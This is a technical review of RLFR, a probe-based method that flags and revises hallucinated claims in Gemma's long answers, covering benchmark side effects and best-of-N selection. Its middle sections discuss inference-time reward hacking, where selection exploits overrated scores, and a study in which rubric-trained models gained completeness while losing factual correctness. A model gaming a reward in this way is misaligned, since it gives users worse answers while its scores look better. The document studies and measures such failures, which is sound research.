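Untrained Gemma therefore gets more than half of the full reduction when it works with the probes and inserts its own revisions. On Goodfire's website, Prasad and colleagues report its gain from later text as 24.9 points, slightly below the 25.9 in their detailed results. They attribute this gain to the decision to insert revisions, regardless of their quality.

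Training adds about 25 points to this. Ten come from better first drafts, nine from a larger improvement in later text and six from better revisions. Choosing among 32 revisions adds the last point or two. But these shares depend on the order in which the parts are added. Selection might contribute more without training, but the published results don't include a run of the untrained model with both inserted revisions and best-of-32.

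The revisions themselves contribute 12 points when the system inserts them into the answer, compared with 21 when it doesn't, because inserting them leads the model to write fewer false claims that need revising. Leaving the answer unchanged and showing revisions separately would give a total reduction of 31% with one revision per claim, or 33% with the best of 32.

### What the probes catch in use

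The classification probe had an AUC of 0.94 on claims that Gemini had marked out in advance. In the full system, with revisions inserted, detection had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56, so the probes missed 44% of the false claims.

A flag counts as correct if it matches a claim that Gemini marked as false. If it overlaps with no such claim, Gemini checks the flagged text with web search, and the flag still counts as correct if the search shows the text is unsupported. This second check is reasonable because Gemini may have failed to extract the claim the first time, but it can only raise the precision.

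An average answer from the full system contains 9.6 false claims:

| Outcome | False claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Flagged and fixed | 1.2 |
| Flagged and correctly retracted | 1.9 |
| Flagged but badly revised | 2.3 |
| Missed by the probes | 4.2 |

The missed claims limit what better revisions could achieve. If every revision of a flagged false claim had succeeded and nothing else had changed, the total reduction would have been about 71%.

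When the system leaves the answers unchanged, recall is slightly higher (0.61) and precision is 0.88. Recall is lower with inserted revisions even though the probes miss about a third fewer false claims (4.2 per answer instead of 6.2), because the number they catch falls even more, from 9.6 to 5.4. Inserting revisions thus seems to prevent some errors that the probes would not have flagged.

### The cost of false alarms

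The probes also flag about 0.9 true claims per answer, and the full system revises nearly all of them. These revisions offset almost 30% of the reduction in hallucinations from successful revisions. Without these unnecessary revisions, the total reduction would be about 63%.

The formula counts a wrongly revised true claim the same as a false claim. This is too harsh if the revision only advises the reader to check a date, but it may be too lenient if the revision denies that a real court case exists.

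False alarms also limit how far a lower threshold could help. Suppose a flagged claim has a probability p of being false. With the trained model, revising it removes a false claim with probability p × 0.58 and spoils a true one with probability 1 − p. The direct benefit is positive only if

p > 1 / (1 + 0.58) = 0.63.

If the probe's scores are calibrated, the threshold of 0.7 is close to this limit. Lowering it much would catch more false claims, but revising the additional flagged claims would probably do more direct harm than good. This calculation assumes that revisions succeed equally often at every score and ignores their effect on later text. A model that could keep its true claims when they are flagged would allow a lower threshold.

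### Sampling more revisions from the untrained model

To measure the benefit of selection without training, Prasad and colleagues sampled up to 256 responses from untrained Gemma for each flagged claim and left the answers unchanged. As before, they chose the most common action by vote, then used the probe to pick the best response with that action. For comparison, they had Gemma grade the same responses in writing from 1 to 10 and used those grades in place of the probe scores.

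| Responses per claim | Fixed, probe selects | All successes, probe selects | All successes, written grades select | True claims maintained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 37% |
| 8 | 9.0% | 26.4% | 21.1% | 9% |
| 32 | 11.4% | 30.7% | 21.8% | 3% |
| 256 | 14.0% | 34.5% | 21.8% | Under 1% |

With the probes, the success rate doubled as the number of responses rose from one to 256. More than half of that gain had occurred by eight responses, and each further doubling of the number of responses added about one to two percentage points. With written grades, the success rate hardly improved after eight responses. Prasad and colleagues put the final gap between the two methods at nearly 15 percentage points, but their figures give about 13.

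The vote is the same in both cases, so the gap comes from how well each score ranks responses with the same action. The probe scores rank them clearly better, but the comparison is as uneven as the earlier training experiment with written grades, because only the probes had learned from graded revisions. A ten-point scale must also produce many ties among 256 responses.

As the last column shows, voting also reduced the share of wrongly flagged true claims that untrained Gemma maintained, from 37% with one response to 3% with 32. For most of these claims, "maintain" must have been a minority choice, so a single response could still choose it but a majority would not. The percentages are identical with probe scores and written grades, which confirms that voting caused the drop. Voting doesn't explain why the trained model maintains almost no true claims, because the same happens with only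 one response per claim.

### Why 32 tries fix only 11%

A single response from untrained Gemma fixes about 4% of the false claims. If all 32 responses had an independent 4% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds would be

1 − 0.96^32 = 0.73.

Yet best-of-32 fixed only 11%. One likely reason is that how often the model states the right fact varies widely between claims, as it does between trivia questions. If the model states the right fact in 40% of its responses for one false claim in ten and never for the other nine, the average is still 4%, but 32 responses would contain a fix for only about 10% of the claims.

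The selection procedure can also lose good corrections. If most responses retract a claim, the vote discards every correction, even one with a high score. If the vote favours correcting, the probe may pick the wrong response. The published figures cover only the selected responses, so they don't show how often each of these happens. Grading all 32 responses for a few hundred claims would show this with modest effort.

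The untrained model does worse partly because it is worse at choosing the action. With 256 responses, it fixed 14.0% of the flagged false claims, close to the trained model's 16.5% with a single response. But it correctly retracted only 20%, compared with 36% for the trained model. Training seems to have taught the model to retract claims it cannot correct, and selecting among responses within the winning action cannot add that ability.

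### Little left to select after training

On the trained model, best-of-32 raised the total reduction in hallucinations from 56.6% to 58.0%. This gain is small and not very certain, since it ranged from 0.6 to 2.2 points across the three seeds.

A likely reason is that training and selection use the same scores. Training has already made high-scoring revisions more common, so the best of 32 improves less on a typical one. The total also doesn't show that the mix of revisions changed. The share of flagged false claims that the system fixed rose from 18% to 22%, while correct retractions fell from 38% to 36%. The formula counts fixes and retractions equally, although a reader learns more from a correct fact than from a warning.

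The system revises about six claims per answer, and each response averages 180 tokens. Best-of-32 sampling generates roughly 36,000 tokens per answer, compared with about 1,100 when the system samples one response per claim. Someone with limited computing power could skip best-of-32 and keep almost all of the measured reduction in hallucinations.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The improvement in later text is the largest part of the reduction and the hardest to explain. Prasad and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that errors compound. A model that has invented a study may go on to invent its authors, year and findings, and an early revision would prevent these later claims.

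There is evidence that language models make false claims to support an earlier wrong answer, even when they can recognize many of those claims as false. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built question sets on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with false claims. When the researchers presented these claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The effect may be weaker in long descriptive answers, because less of the text serves to justify one earlier statement.

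*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) examined long answers that Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters gave to prompts from LongFact++, the collection RLFR also uses. It found that a claim was more likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim than after a supported one. This held even among answers that contained both kinds of claim, which helps to rule out the explanation that some topics are harder than others. But a single answer can also have easy and hard parts, such as a familiar summary followed by a list of citations, and errors would then cluster without causing one another.

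*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* reports an experiment that avoids this problem by planting errors. The researchers changed facts in the first sentence of a biography, such as the date of birth, and let GPT-4o continue. This lowered the precision of the first sentence from 97% to 83%. Precision in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and over all the text after the first sentence it rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. In unaltered biographies, errors in neighbouring claims had a correlation of about 0.1, and errors in claims further apart had no significant correlation.

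Compounding probably accounts for part of the 35-point reduction, but how much is unknown. It could hardly explain a reduction that large if Gemma behaved like GPT-4o. But Gemma invents whole studies and legal disputes that it can then elaborate, whereas little else in a biography depends on an exact date of birth. Gemma also makes many more errors: 28% of its claims are false on prompts that demand as much detail as possible.

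### Revisions as a lesson in caution

The second explanation is that the revisions make the model more careful in general. After several passages in which the writer stops to check a claim, the model may treat the task as one that requires accuracy and avoid doubtful details even on unrelated points.

The untrained model's results fit this explanation. Only 21% of its inserted revisions of false claims succeeded, compared with 56% for the trained model with one revision per claim. Yet inserting them reduced false claims in its answers by 26%, compared with 39% for the trained model. The model that Goodfire fine-tuned on successful revisions gained 32.9 points from later text, close to RLFR's 35, although its revisions contributed only 7.8 points. Revision quality therefore matters less than it would if the benefit came only from adding correct facts to the text. Compounding remains possible,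 though, because even a failed correction often rejects the invented detail before adding a new mistake.

Prasad and colleagues also looked for signs of caution in the activations. They ran answers through the untrained model and grouped the tokens by how similar their middle-layer activations were. In the trained model's answers, the tokens of a flagged claim and its revision formed clusters, and the clusters from several revisions merged into a larger one. Prasad and colleagues take this as a sign that each revision prepares the model to be accurate in what follows. But the analysis is preliminary, and they found no such clusters in the untrained model's answers. The clusters cannot be necessary for most of the in-context reduction, because the untrained model still gets about three quarters of it.

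A simpler possibility is that the model has less room for false claims. Inserted revisions count towards the length limit, so the model may stop before it reaches the facts it is most likely to get wrong. The average number of claims per answer fell from 63.4 to 59.1 when the system inserted revisions. The missing claims would explain only about one of the 6.2 false claims that disappeared if they were false as often as the rest, and only about 4.3 if they were all false. The share of claims that were false also fell, from 25% to 16%, but true statements in the revisions may have lowered this share, because the finished answer includes them.

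Sorting later claims by whether they depend on a revised claim would help show whether compounding or caution is the main cause of their improvement. Compounding should reduce errors mainly among dependent claims, while caution should also reduce them among unrelated ones. Another useful test would be to tell the untrained model to leave out anything it isn't sure of, without probes or revisions. The published results include no such baseline, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in later text a plain instruction could achieve.

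## When stronger selection makes answers worse

Choosing the best of 32 revisions added little to the trained RLFR system but did no harm. When the score is less reliable, choosing from more candidates can lead to worse answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value most. Likewise, the candidate with the highest score is often one whose score is too high.

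### Why quality can rise and then fall

Suppose a model's answers to a question fall into three groups (the numbers are invented):

| Group | Share of answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20% | 0.80 |
| Wrong | 79% | 0.40 |
| Wrong but overrated | 1% | 0.95 |

Best-of-N picks an overrated answer whenever the batch contains one. It picks a right answer if the batch contains at least one right answer and no overrated ones, which happens with probability 0.99^N − 0.79^N.

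| N | Average score of the chosen answer | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 57% |
| 14 | 0.80 | 83% |
| 32 | 0.84 | 72% |
| 256 | 0.94 | 8% |

With few candidates, the main risk is that none of them is right, and drawing more reduces that risk. Beyond 14 candidates, the growing chance that the scorer overrates a wrong answer outweighs this benefit. The average score keeps rising throughout, so it doesn't reveal the problem. An ordinary test of the scorer wouldn't reveal it either, because the scorer would do very well, with an AUC of 0.99.

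### How far best-of-N moves the output

Best-of-N can make any particular answer at most N times as likely as before, because each of the N draws has only the original chance of producing it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the overall change. It is the average, over the selected answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. For best-of-N,

KL ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N.

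| N | Upper bound on KL | Equivalent factor, e^KL |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 12 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 95 |

At N = 256, selection can make the chosen answers up to 95 times as likely as before, on geometric average. Each doubling of N adds less than 0.7 to the bound.

Researchers used to treat this formula as exact, but it is only an upper bound. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2025) credits Beirami and colleagues with the correction. If a model always writes the same answer, for example, selection changes nothing and the divergence is zero for every N.

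The bound doesn't show whether the change is good or bad. But best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely, so a larger N leaves more room for rare scoring errors to affect the output. This helps to explain the later fall in quality. If the scorer overrates one answer in 10,000, best-of-4 picks such an answer at most 0.04% of the time and best-of-256 at most 2.6%.

### Is there always a single peak?

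Let u be an answer's percentile among the model's answers when ranked by score, and let q(u) be the average quality at that percentile. The expected quality of best-of-N is

∫ q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1.

In one of Khalaf and colleagues' examples, q(u) is proportional to u^12 × (1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1, so quality rises up to the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero at the top. By their formula, expected quality is 0.19 for a single sample, peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13 samples, and falls to 0.12 with 256, which is worse than not selecting.

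They state a theorem that expected quality changes direction at most once as N grows, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They claim this for any bounded measure of quality, which appears to be too general. Suppose we change the example above so that one answer in 10,000, taken from the overrated group, is right and has a score of 0.99. Accuracy then climbs to 83%, drops to about 5% near N = 460, and climbs again to 63% at N = 10,000. The theorem does hold if quality changes direction at most once as the score increases.

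### Softer selection

Soft best-of-N also samples N candidates, but it doesn't always take the top one. It picks candidate i with probability

exp(λ × score_i) / (sum of exp(λ × score) over all candidates).

At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. In the invented example, a typical batch of 256 contains about 51 right answers and two or three overrated wrong ones. The right answers score slightly lower, but there are so many more of them that at λ = 10 the system picks one about 77% of the time, compared with 8% for best-of-256. Best-of-14 does better, at 83%, with far fewer samples.

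Soft best-of-N has two settings, N and λ. Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose best-of-Poisson, which has only one, μ. For each question, the system draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, samples that many candidates plus one, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Unlike N, μ can take any positive value, which allows finer control.

Best-of-Poisson also comes close to the best possible trade-off between a high average score and a small KL divergence. The optimal method would weight every possible answer by exp(λ × score), but a language model has far too many possible answers to compute this. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-Poisson's divergence is at most 0.007 higher than the optimal method's at the same average score. However, a high score doesn't guarantee a good answer, and best-of-Poisson still takes the top-scoring candidate, so it can also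 pick overrated answers.

### How HedgeTune chooses the strength

Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm HedgeTune looks for the strength of selection at which quality peaks. For best-of-N it works as follows:

1. Someone collects a set of answers that have both a score and a trusted judgement of quality, for example from a stronger model.
2. The algorithm converts each score to a percentile u.
3. It searches for the N at which expected quality stops rising, which is where

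∫ q(u) × (1 + N log u) × u^(N−1) du = 0.

4. It rounds N to a whole number.

The factor 1 + N log u is positive for answers that a slightly larger N would favour and negative for the others. At N = 12, the dividing line is the 92nd percentile. Soft best-of-N has a similar condition. λ is best when a higher score is no longer associated with higher quality among the answers the method tends to select within a batch. HedgeTune is less reliable for soft best-of-N because the theorem doesn't cover it and the calculation can be numerically unstable.

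The tuning happens once, before the system goes into use, and doesn't require access to the language model. Most of the work is collecting the trusted judgements. A small random sample can miss the errors that matter most. In the example where 1% of answers are overrated, a sample of 100 judged answers would contain no overrated answers 37% of the time, and the tuned N would then be too high.

### Tests on summaries, instructions and exam questions

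In the first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post with a small language model. They treated one reward model's scores as the true quality and made a faulty copy that reversed the order of the top scores. With the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ beat ordinary best-of-N by about 10% once N reached roughly 50, measured by the chance that the chosen summary was at least 10% better than a random one. This shows that tuning can help with such a fault, but not how common the fault is, because Khalaf and colleagues built it into the score.

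The second experiment let the faults arise naturally. It used 800 prompts and 12,600 responses to each, generated by a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Khalaf and colleagues treated the scores from a reward model trained on human preferences as the true quality. They then trained much smaller reward models, with 44 million parameters, on between 10,000 and 80,000 of that model's preferences, sometimes with 25% of the labels flipped.

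Quality often rose and then fell as N grew, especially when the small models had learned from flipped labels or few examples. A well-chosen λ kept quality near its peak. With some scorers, selection lowered quality from the start, so picking an answer at random worked best. With others, quality fell or stayed flat before rising at large N, so someone testing only small N could wrongly conclude that more samples would never help.

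The measure of true quality in this experiment was a learned score, and the scorers were tiny. In slides for the 2025 conference version, Khalaf and colleagues also report benefits with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two sets of difficult exam questions with known answers. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes a later method that combines the language model with several reward models and tunes their weights on a small set of trusted judgements. In the paper's tests, quality kept improving with more samples and exceeded that of best-of-N.

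### Feeding good answers back to the model

Yu and colleagues address a different weakness of best-of-N, which is that it draws every candidate from the same distribution. They assume that a model's training text comes from several sources, such as careful and careless writers, and that the model's answers are a mixture of what those sources would say. Suppose there are ten equally common sources and only one ever gives the best answer, which it does 10% of the time. The model then gives that answer 1% of the time, so finding it takes 100 samples on average, compared with ten if every sample came from the right source.

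Earlier answers in the prompt can shift the mixture, because the model continues in the manner of the text before it. Yu and colleagues prove that when the sources differ, the minimum number of samples needed is lower for methods that can use earlier answers than for any method that samples only from the original prompt, including best-of-N. A particular method that uses earlier answers may still need more samples than this minimum.

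Yu and colleagues' method, reward-filtered sequential best-of-N, adds each answer to the prompt if its score reaches a threshold. The model then writes its next candidate from a prompt that includes all the accepted answers. The system returns the highest-scoring answer overall. They claim a stronger guarantee than for best-of-N, given some assumptions about the reward model, and report consistent improvements across several benchmarks.

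Their proof measures success by the same reward the system observes, so it doesn't address the gap between score and quality. The filter can make an error in the score more damaging. In the three-group example, a threshold of 0.7 would initially accept 20 right answers for every overrated one, but a threshold of 0.9 would accept only overrated ones. Each false answer that passes makes similar answers more likely. In factual writing, this could resemble the compounding errors discussed in the previous section.

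### When step scores are too optimistic

Process rewards for reasoning often estimate the probability that a partial solution will lead to a correct final answer. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) found that leading process reward models often overestimate this probability, particularly for weak language models and hard mathematics problems.

This matters when a system uses the score to decide how many samples to draw. If each sample succeeds independently with probability p, the number needed for a chance C of at least one success is

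N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

For C = 0.95, this gives five samples at p = 0.5 and 29 at p = 0.1. If the score is 0.5 but the true probability is 0.1, the system stops at five samples and has only a 41% chance of at least one success.

To correct the scores, Park and colleagues had language models complete each partial solution many times and counted the correct results. They then retrained the reward model's output layer to predict several quantiles of the success probability, including the 10% quantile, a cautious estimate that the true probability should exceed 90% of the time. The training loss for this quantile penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. The system uses a low quantile as p and draws the resulting number of samples, up to a fixed maximum.

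Park and colleagues report that, on mathematics benchmarks, their method has smaller calibration errors than other methods and reduces computation without losing accuracy. But calibration that leaves the ranking of the candidates unchanged cannot stop best-of-N from picking an overrated answer.

Adaptive sampling also gives the hardest questions the most samples. This could backfire when the model lacks a fact, because extra samples then only add convincing errors to choose from. Park and colleagues mention declining to answer as an alternative.

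Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate two causes of error in a scorer's estimates. The score may differ from the success rate of the model that produced the scorer's training data, or the model now in use may succeed less often than that model did. If the score is 0.7, the original model succeeds 60% of the time, and the current one succeeds 30% of the time, the first cause accounts for 0.1 of the total error of 0.4 and the second for 0.3.

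BayesianPRM uses several scorers. A small network estimates how reliable each scorer is for a given partial solution, and these estimates set the scorers' weights. The method then multiplies each weight by exp(−score/β), which shifts weight toward the scorers that gave low scores, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

BayesianPRM penalizes disagreement among scorers, which can change the ranking. Suppose two equally reliable scorers give one candidate 0.95 and 0.35 and another 0.6 and 0.6. A plain average ranks the first candidate higher, 0.65 to 0.60. With β = 0.4, the first candidate's score drops to 0.46 and the second's stays at 0.60, so the second ranks higher. The penalty offers little protection when the scorers all overrate the same candidate. Qiao and colleagues report more accurate scores and better selection on reasoning problems that involve images.

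For factual claims, the second cause of error largely disappears, because the truth of a finished claim doesn't depend on which model writes the rest of the answer. The first cause remains, and probes trained on the same grader's labels may well share the mistakes in those labels.

### What a factuality study should report

These experiments used preferences, exam questions, mathematics and visual reasoning, and none measured false claims in long answers. They show that overoptimization can happen, but not the N at which it would affect a factual system. RLFR's success rate was still rising at 256 revisions per claim.

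A factuality study should therefore report both the average score of the selected answers and their quality according to an independent grader at several values of N, such as 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. If the score keeps rising while quality levels off or falls, selection has begun to exploit errors in the score. Neither results at a single N nor the scorer's AUC can show this. The quality measure should cover both factual precision and recall.

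A grader is not independent of the scorer if it also labelled the scorer's training data, as Gemini did for RLFR. A study could use a different model as the grader, or have people check a sample that includes many of the highest-scoring answers, which are the most likely to be overrated.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used three judges from different model families to evaluate models trained against a separate verifier. The verifier applied a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. When the rubric left out important kinds of failure, the trained models improved mainly in completeness, while their factual correctness declined. This happened in training, but selection at inference could exploit the same gaps.

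The curves don't require a new experiment for each N. If the grader judges M candidates for a question and the study ranks them from the lowest score to the highest, the i-th candidate wins a random batch of N with probability

C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the grades with these probabilities gives the expected quality for every N up to M, although the estimates become noisy as N approaches M. For RLFR, the study would instead have to draw random batches from the graded revisions, to allow for the vote on the action. At $0.035 per search request, grading 256 revisions for each of 300 claims would cost about $2,700. The same grades could serve to tune N, provided that the final results come from other questions.

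## Testing whether general performance survives

A model can make fewer false claims and still lose other skills, leave out useful facts, or write answers that are tiresome to read. Prasad and colleagues checked RLFR for such side effects with ten benchmarks, a count of claims, a blind comparison of answers, and a measure of how much training had changed the model. The results are fairly good evidence that the trained model, running alone, still works much like the original. They are weaker evidence about the full system, which adds probes and inserted revisions and is the version with 58% fewer hallucinations.

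### Ten benchmarks

Prasad and colleagues used the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program from the research group EleutherAI, to test Gemma before and after training. The table gives scores in percent and includes Google's published scores where the paper lists them.

| Benchmark | Content | Untrained | Trained | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Likeliest continuation of a passage | 83.8 | 83.6 | |
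| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 78.1 | 78.5 | |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 72.5 | 72.9 | |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 76.9 | 76.9 | |
| WinoGrande | Which person or thing a sentence refers to | 76.6 | 76.6 | |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 55.4 | 55.2 | 85.7 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 69.2 | 67.2 | 71.9 |
| MATH | Competition math | 23.3 | 23.0 | 83.8 |
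| GSM8K | School math | 72.3 | 73.0 | 94.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 26.3 | 27.3 | |

In the first five tests, the harness compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer choices. These tests can reveal damage to the model's knowledge, but not a change in how it writes, because it generates no text. In the other five, the model writes a response and the harness extracts the final answer from it.

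Nine of the ten scores changed by a point or less, and MMLU fell by two points. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the trained model performs about as well as the original on all ten.

### Which changes are larger than chance

A benchmark is a sample of questions, so its score has a standard error. For a score p on n questions,

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n).

The full MMLU test has about 14,000 questions. If the harness used all of them, the standard errors are

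√(0.692 × 0.308 / 14,000) = 0.39 points for the untrained model,

√(0.672 × 0.328 / 14,000) = 0.40 points for the trained one.

The standard error of the difference is √(0.39² + 0.40²), or 0.56 points. The two-point drop is 3.6 times as large, and chance alone would produce a change of that size about once in 3,000 tests. Even with ten benchmarks to choose from, chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The calculation treats the two scores as independent, although both models answered the same questions. Ignoring this overlap usually overstates the standard error, so the evidence for a drop is probably stronger than calculated here.

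With a random subset of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 2.1 points and the drop would mean nothing.

A real drop of two points would mean about 280 fewer correct answers on the benchmark that most directly tests factual knowledge. That loss may be acceptable in exchange for fewer hallucinations. The lower score could also result from how the model formats its answers. The harness searches the model's text for the answer, and a model trained to write passages like "actually, let me check that" may phrase its answers in ways the search misses. Comparing how often the harness found no answer for each model would help show whether formatting explains the drop.

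GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the trained model's one-point gain amounts to two more correct answers, 54 instead of 52. The standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, so a change would have to reach almost nine points to be distinguishable from chance variation. Both scores are also close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so they had little room to fall.

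### Scores far below the published ones

The untrained model scored 23.3% on MATH, compared with a published score of 83.8%. It also scored below the published results on BBH, by 30 points, and on GSM8K, by 22. Prasad and colleagues suggest that differences in prompts, answer extraction and scoring may explain the gaps.

The comparison is fair because both models went through the same procedure, but it is not very sensitive. If the published MATH score of 83.8 is right and the harness reports 23.3 only because it fails to credit most correct answers, then it credits just 28% of them (23.3/83.8). A five-point drop in true accuracy after training would then lower the measured score by only 1.4 points. The standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points on the full set of 5,000 problems, so a drop that small could be mistaken for noise. The stable MATH score is therefore weak evidence that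 the model kept its mathematical ability.

### Which version of RLFR each test used

The descriptions of the benchmark setup and the preference test mention only the two models, without probes or revisions, so neither covers the full system.

| Test | Revisions inserted? | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Ten benchmarks | No | Other skills |
| Claims per answer | Measured both ways | How informative the answers are |
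| Blind preference test | No | Overall quality |
| Divergence from the untrained model | Yes, according to the paper's index of results | How much training changed the model |

The missing combination matters because the probes were trained on long factual answers and may behave differently on other text. In a math solution, they could flag a correct intermediate result, and the trained model almost always acts on a flag. It would then continue the solution from the inserted "correction". Nobody has published a measurement of how often this happens. Switching the probes off for math and programming could avoid the problem, but the system would then need a reliable way to identify factual requests.

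### Counting claims

The trained model's answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 for the untrained model, so it did not reduce its false claims by writing fewer claims. Both averages varied by less than half a claim across seeds. With inserted revisions, the average fell to 59.1. Prasad and colleagues expected some decline because they think the revisions make the model more cautious.

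In the detailed results, subtracting the false claims leaves about 46 claims per answer for the untrained model and 49.5 for the full system. The full system's answers therefore make fewer claims overall mainly because they contain fewer false ones.

This is encouraging, but some of the 49.5 claims are not facts that a reader can use. The count includes claims that Gemini could not decide on, and it may include replacement facts that the revisions added. The system also wrongly revises about 0.9 true claims per answer, which remain in the text with a denial or a doubt attached.

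Counting claims also doesn't show whether they are worth making. If an answer gives the name of the journal instead of a study's main finding, the number of claims stays the same. In image captioning, a user can trade coverage for accuracy by changing one weight, but RLFR could cause a similar trade without anyone choosing it.

### Giving important facts more weight

The weighted recall of Jafari and colleagues could detect this kind of loss. A language model rates each fact on their reference list from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. With r for relevance and s for salience, the importance of a fact is

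importance = α × (r − 1)/4 + β × (s − 1)/4,

where α and β set the balance between the two ratings. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts that the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list.

Suppose the list for an invented chemist has four facts, and α and β are both 1:

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| She discovered a new class of catalysts | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
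| She was born in Szeged in 1931 | 4 | 4 | 1.50 |
| She taught in Vienna for 30 years | 4 | 3 | 1.25 |
| She kept bees | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

An answer that leaves out the catalysts and one that leaves out the bees both have a plain recall of 75%, but the first has a weighted recall of 60% and the second has 95%.

Jafari and colleagues' experiments also show why the number of claims is a poor substitute for recall. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 8.1 claims for each fact on the reference list, and GPT-4o-mini wrote 5.2. Gemini's longer answers covered only slightly more of the list (44.4% against 42.6%), and their precision was ten points lower. The models generally covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full list.

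Using this measure on RLFR would require some changes. The LongFact lists contained only 7.4 facts per question on average, whereas Gemma's answers contain more than 60 claims. A list that short would show the loss of a central fact but not a gradual loss of useful detail. The two ratings also overlap more than their definitions suggest, because the instructions to the rating model describe salience as importance for answering the question. Errors in retrieval and extraction also affect the list, and if the documents are poor, an answer can lose recall for leaving out something that doesn't matter.

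### A blind comparison of whole answers

For each of the 999 test prompts, Prasad and colleagues showed Gemini one answer from the untrained model and one from the trained model, in random order. Gemini, which could search the web, chose the better answer based on accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity. The trained model won 508 comparisons and lost 491.

The standard error of a win rate near 50% is √(0.25/999), or 1.6 points, so the true rate probably lies between 48% and 54%. This rules out a large decline in the quality that Gemini judged. Reliably detecting a true rate of 48% would take about 5,000 pairs.

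A tie is also slightly odd, because the trained model's answers contained 10% fewer false claims, accuracy was one of the criteria, and the judge could look things up. Perhaps the improvement was too small for Gemini to detect across answers with more than 60 claims, in which case it would probably also miss an equally small loss of clarity. Or the answers may have become slightly worse in some other respect, which offset the gain. Separate scores for the four qualities could distinguish these cases, which a single verdict cannot do.

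The larger problem is that the answers in the preference test contained no revisions, so the test did not measure how readers react to them. With the full system, a reader sees about six interruptions per answer, each casting doubt on something the answer has just stated. Some people may welcome these as a sign of care, while others may find them exhausting or lose confidence in the rest of the answer.

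### How far training moved the model

Prasad and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the two models assign to every possible next token at each position in an answer. The table shows the average KL divergence between these two sets of probabilities for tokens within claims.

| Answers written by | True claims | False claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.0127 | 0.0166 | 31% |
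| Trained model | 0.0151 | 0.0187 | 24% |

(The main text of the paper gives the difference as 10–20%, which doesn't match these figures.)

All four values are small. If the untrained model gave each of two tokens a 50% probability, a divergence of 0.0127 would correspond to a shift to about 58/42, and a divergence of 0.0166 to about 59/41.

Prasad and colleagues take the gap as evidence that training mainly changed how the model handles false claims. But the change on true claims was more than three quarters as large as the change on false claims, so the training was not very selective. The gap may also arise because models are often less certain when they write something false, and almost any training changes uncertain choices more than near-certain ones. Comparing true and false tokens about which the untrained model was equally uncertain would remove this effect. Another test would be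 to check whether the model fine-tuned on successful revisions, whose first drafts did not improve, has the same gap.

Prasad and colleagues warn that the results vary widely between seeds, and their index of results lists only one training run for this measurement. Even a reliable measurement would show only how much the model changed, not whether it got better or worse, because a token can become less likely for good or bad reasons. The comparison also uses only factual prompts, so it would miss changes in other kinds of writing.

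### Answers that fall apart

The clearest known damage to readability is in the roughly 3% of answers that derail, typically after an incorrect early revision. In one of them, the *Silverthorne Lumber* answer, the model repeatedly discussed a real court case and then denied knowing of it.

About 30 of the 999 answers (3%) were derailed, which is too few to move most averages. But someone who asks 20 such questions has a 46% chance of getting at least one derailed answer (1 − 0.97^20). The rate may be lower in ordinary use, because the test prompts ask for as many details as possible, which leads to more revisions.

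The main measure of hallucination can hide the problem because it scores each claim separately. A correct retraction counts as a success even when the answer as a whole has become useless. A reader would probably prefer an answer with three wrong dates to one that repeatedly retracts what it said about its subject. The benchmarks and the preference test cannot reveal the problem either, because they don't use inserted revisions.

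Early in the project, the model sometimes treated a revision as text from someone else and referred to a "you" who had corrected it. This happened more often when the researchers wrote test revisions themselves, but they no longer see it.

### One grader for labels and results

Gemini 2.5 Pro produced both the training labels and the final verdicts, using the same prompts and tools, and it also judged the preference test. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that most of the labels are therefore consistent by construction.

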